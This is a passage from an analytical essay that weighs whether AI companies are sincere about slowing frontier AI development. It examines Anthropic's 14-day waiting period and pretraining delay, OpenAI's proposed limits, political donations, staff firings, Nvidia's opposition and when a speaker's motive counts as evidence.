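4. A waiting period would keep a significantly more capable model from helping to improve its successors. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen.
5. A model that reached certain levels of capability could not go ahead without matching gains in safety and security.

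The second and fifth principles would let officials stop a company's most valuable project. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret judgements. Lifland supports the power to block models but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable, because nobody yet knows how to assess these risks well. Lifland would rather limit the compute that companies spend on research, which inspectors can count.

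A proposal places no burden on a company until somebody enacts it, so the list is closer to a warning than a sacrifice. It also came just after the midterm elections, when the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and calls for tighter rules were growing. A company that expected regulation anyway would want lawmakers to consider its own draft.

Two details are harder to explain that way. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he says that obeying it should not protect companies from being sued for harm they carelessly cause. A company that wanted a mild national law to shield it from stricter state laws and lawsuits would ask for the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes much of Amodei's essay in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but strongly agrees with him on both.

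OpenAI published its own proposals the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve, and companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, since a threshold can be a real limit, but the proposal does not yet commit OpenAI to anything because the limits can change and have no numbers attached.

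### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic also announced several steps of its own, which Amodei calls experiments. One is the 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, though safety and security staff may use the model straight away. Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January, and may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

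The 14 days are between a sixth and a quarter of the period Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from competition and investors. The recommendation could still be sincere, since a company can reasonably accept a longer wait if its rivals must accept it too. However, waiting only 14 days requires little sacrifice from the company.

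Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates the effect at only two or three days. If that is right, the delay adds little safety and gives up little of Anthropic's lead, so it is weaker evidence about the company's motives than the six-week figure suggests.

Readers on the forum LessWrong argued about whether the pause was sincere within hours of the announcement. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Archimedes asked whether the pause was "safety-washing", suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young replied that someone inside would blow the whistle on a fake pause. RogerDearnaley thought the critics were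 overlooking the more expensive steps.

Anthropic's most expensive step may be reassigning staff. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards from teams that make its models more capable. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Experienced AI researchers are scarce, and a company cannot easily fake their reassignment, because their colleagues know where they work. But the move also has a commercial benefit, because better security protects Anthropic's models from theft. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

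Anthropic's shares were up about 8% at $98.85 in early trading after the company announced a delay, The Straits Times reported. They had dipped below their offer price of $83 the week before. At that point, the announcement appeared to have gained shareholders about $7 a share.

If Anthropic had expected this, the delay would be weak evidence of sincerity. But one morning's price is a poor guide to what it expected. The shares had recovered most of the way to that level before the market opened, and investors may have been reacting to the rest of the announcement or to something else. The test depends on the cost the company foresaw when it made the decision, which outsiders don't know.

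Anthropic was also under pressure from people it might have considered allies. A few days before its shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco office called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. An insincere company might respond to such criticism with much the same package. But the waiting period alone would probably have satisfied most of the public, so the reassignment of senior staff is some evidence of sincerity.

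### Why Amodei won't stop

Amodei rejects a full stop because he believes that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not build it safely. He does not name a test result that would change his mind, so it is hard for others to hold him to this promise.

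These reasons rest on Amodei's view that the chance of an AI disaster is not fixed and that careful developers can lower it. He wants Anthropic to start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its good practices. For example, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become more interested in the practices.

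Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He also claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz thinks this amounts to running two races at once, because Anthropic, by racing to build superintelligence, draws others into that race as well as into the competition over safety. He also thinks the "top" is still woefully inadequate. Amodei admits that a company in second place can also set an example, so Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic needs to lead. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act in ways that aren't obvious from outside. Those forced choices make it harder to use Bayes' rule to infer the company's motives, because they look like evidence of motive but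 aren't.

Häggström is angrier. He makes what he considers an optimistic assumption, that Anthropic will train six more generations of models before it loses the ability to stop them. At fourteen days per generation, that comes to 84 extra days. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whether or not competitors do the same.

That principle is hard to dispute if a company's own delay postpones the disaster. Amodei would deny that it always does, because a less careful developer might get there first. RogerDearnaley illustrates this with invented figures. If things go well 80% of the time when Anthropic wins a fast race and 60% of the time when someone else does, then dropping out makes a good outcome less likely, unless Anthropic's presence makes everyone else go faster, as Mowshowitz thinks it does. But this dispute is about stopping altogether,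 and it gives Anthropic no obvious reason to wait 14 days instead of 30.

### Releases, spending and dismissals

The companies have kept releasing stronger models. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Sol in November, and Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, shortly before its shares began trading. These releases are consistent with Amodei's call for pacing, which never ruled out new models, and the companies had started work on them long before. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for catching misuse. The timing matters in interpreting that step, because a company loses least from a pause when it has just released something.

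Spending plans have not shrunk either. Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion between them in 2026, mostly on AI, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, whose head endorsed Amodei's first essay. Companies commit this money years ahead, and data centres also run existing models, so the totals are weak evidence about anyone's sincerity in September. If a company cancelled some of its planned spending in order to slow down AI, that would be very strong evidence of its sincerity.

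Political donations are more awkward for OpenAI. In August 2025 Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million. It favours a single national set of rules over separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety. Brockman gave money to oppose one of the few safety laws available, and his name is now on an essay that proposes limits without numbers, though he may sincerely think that 50 sets of rules would be unworkable. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. That donation fits both Amodei's stated beliefs and a wish for rules that suit Anthropic.

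On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

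If OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals show almost nothing about its motives, since a sincere company also has secrets to protect. But if Korbak's is right, they are strong evidence that OpenAI wanted outside inspection only on its own terms. Outsiders cannot check which account is closer to the truth. In either case, the dismissals may have discouraged open disagreement about safety, as the three fear. Young's confidence that someone would expose a fake pause depends on employees at any company believing they can speak without losing their jobs.

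### Opponents of a slowdown

Parekh recalls that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's first essay while other technology executives welcomed it. Nvidia sells most of the chips that train frontier models, so it would lose from a slowdown and from the export controls that Amodei wants to accompany it. In the spring of 2025, American limits on a single chip designed for China led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge.

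The test does not support the conclusion that Huang opposes a slowdown for the money. A chip seller who thinks the danger is exaggerated would oppose a slowdown, and so would one who privately fears AI but wants the revenue. If both are equally likely to say what Huang has said, his opposition does not change the odds of either explanation.

A statement that hurts the speaker is more useful. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's AI chips. PBS News reported that he told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing them. The admission helps the case for the controls he has fought. But he was speaking to senators who were investigating his company, so he may have had little choice.

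Huang has also argued that AI is safer when developers work in the open than when they work in private and ask the world to trust them. Nvidia benefits when more companies build models, but the argument has some merit regardless of who makes it, and the heavy redactions in METR's November assessment support it. Amodei would reply that published methods also help careless developers.

Investors have interests on both sides, since a slowdown could hurt start-ups and help today's leaders. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell in June on news that OpenAI might delay its stock market listing. Sacks, who dared the companies to slow down first, is a venture investor, and Amodei owns shares in Anthropic, but these interests don't show that either man is wrong.

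Groups such as Leading the Future show that political spending can be large without being a costly signal. Spending $100 million proves that donors care about the result. But if a law would cost a donor's companies $1 billion and the campaign has a one in five chance of stopping it, the campaign is worth $200 million to that donor, who would pay $100 million for it even with no opinion about superintelligence. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's $20 million.

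Campaigners for a pause have interests too, since alarm brings in donations and readers. But these gains are small compared with the fortunes in the AI industry, and many campaigners could earn far more by joining it. They therefore probably believe what they say, though they may still be wrong.

### When motive matters

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the evidence for it. When the evidence is public, the speaker's motives add nothing to it. Anyone can check whether a 14-day waiting period for each of six generations adds up to 84 days, or whether a rival gains by racing when the other side pauses. An argument for or against a pause is equally sound whether a chip seller or a frightened person makes it.

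A person's motive can still be a reason to check their claims more carefully. A reader with limited time may sensibly start by checking figures from someone who profits from them, but it is a fallacy to judge the figures by motive instead of checking them.

Motive is part of the evidence when outsiders must take a claim on trust, because it affects how much weight the claim deserves. Suppose a company has private test results and announces that its new model is safe. It might make that announcement 95% of the time if the model were safe, and perhaps 60% of the time if it were unsafe, because it has a share price to protect. An inspector with nothing to gain might also announce that a safe model is safe 95% of the time, but say the same of an unsafe one only 10% of the time. Starting from even odds, the company's announcement raises the chance that the model is safe to 61%, while the inspector's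 would raise it to 90%.

Much of the argument about a pause rests on company claims that outsiders cannot verify. Anthropic says that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one caused its delay. According to Nolan, rumours had spread that weekend that the company had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption. Anthropic has not confirmed them, and some experts think they are exaggerated or mistaken. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for why it delayed, and only OpenAI's word for what its investigation found. Inspectors who can publish without permission would help most in cases like these, because people would no longer have to guess at motives.

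Motive also matters when interested parties draft the rules, because the details may favour them even if the danger is real and a rule is needed. A legislator who knows what a company stands to gain can tell which clauses to examine most closely. In Amodei's framework these would include the export controls, which hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and the choice of evaluators. His clauses on state laws and liability need less suspicion, because they expose Anthropic to more regulation and more lawsuits.

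The waiting period would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". In estimating a two-month delay, Lifland generously assumes that every small improvement would trigger it. If a 5% improvement did not count as significant, a company could make ten of them in a row, ending up with a model about 63% better by the same measure, without ever having to wait.
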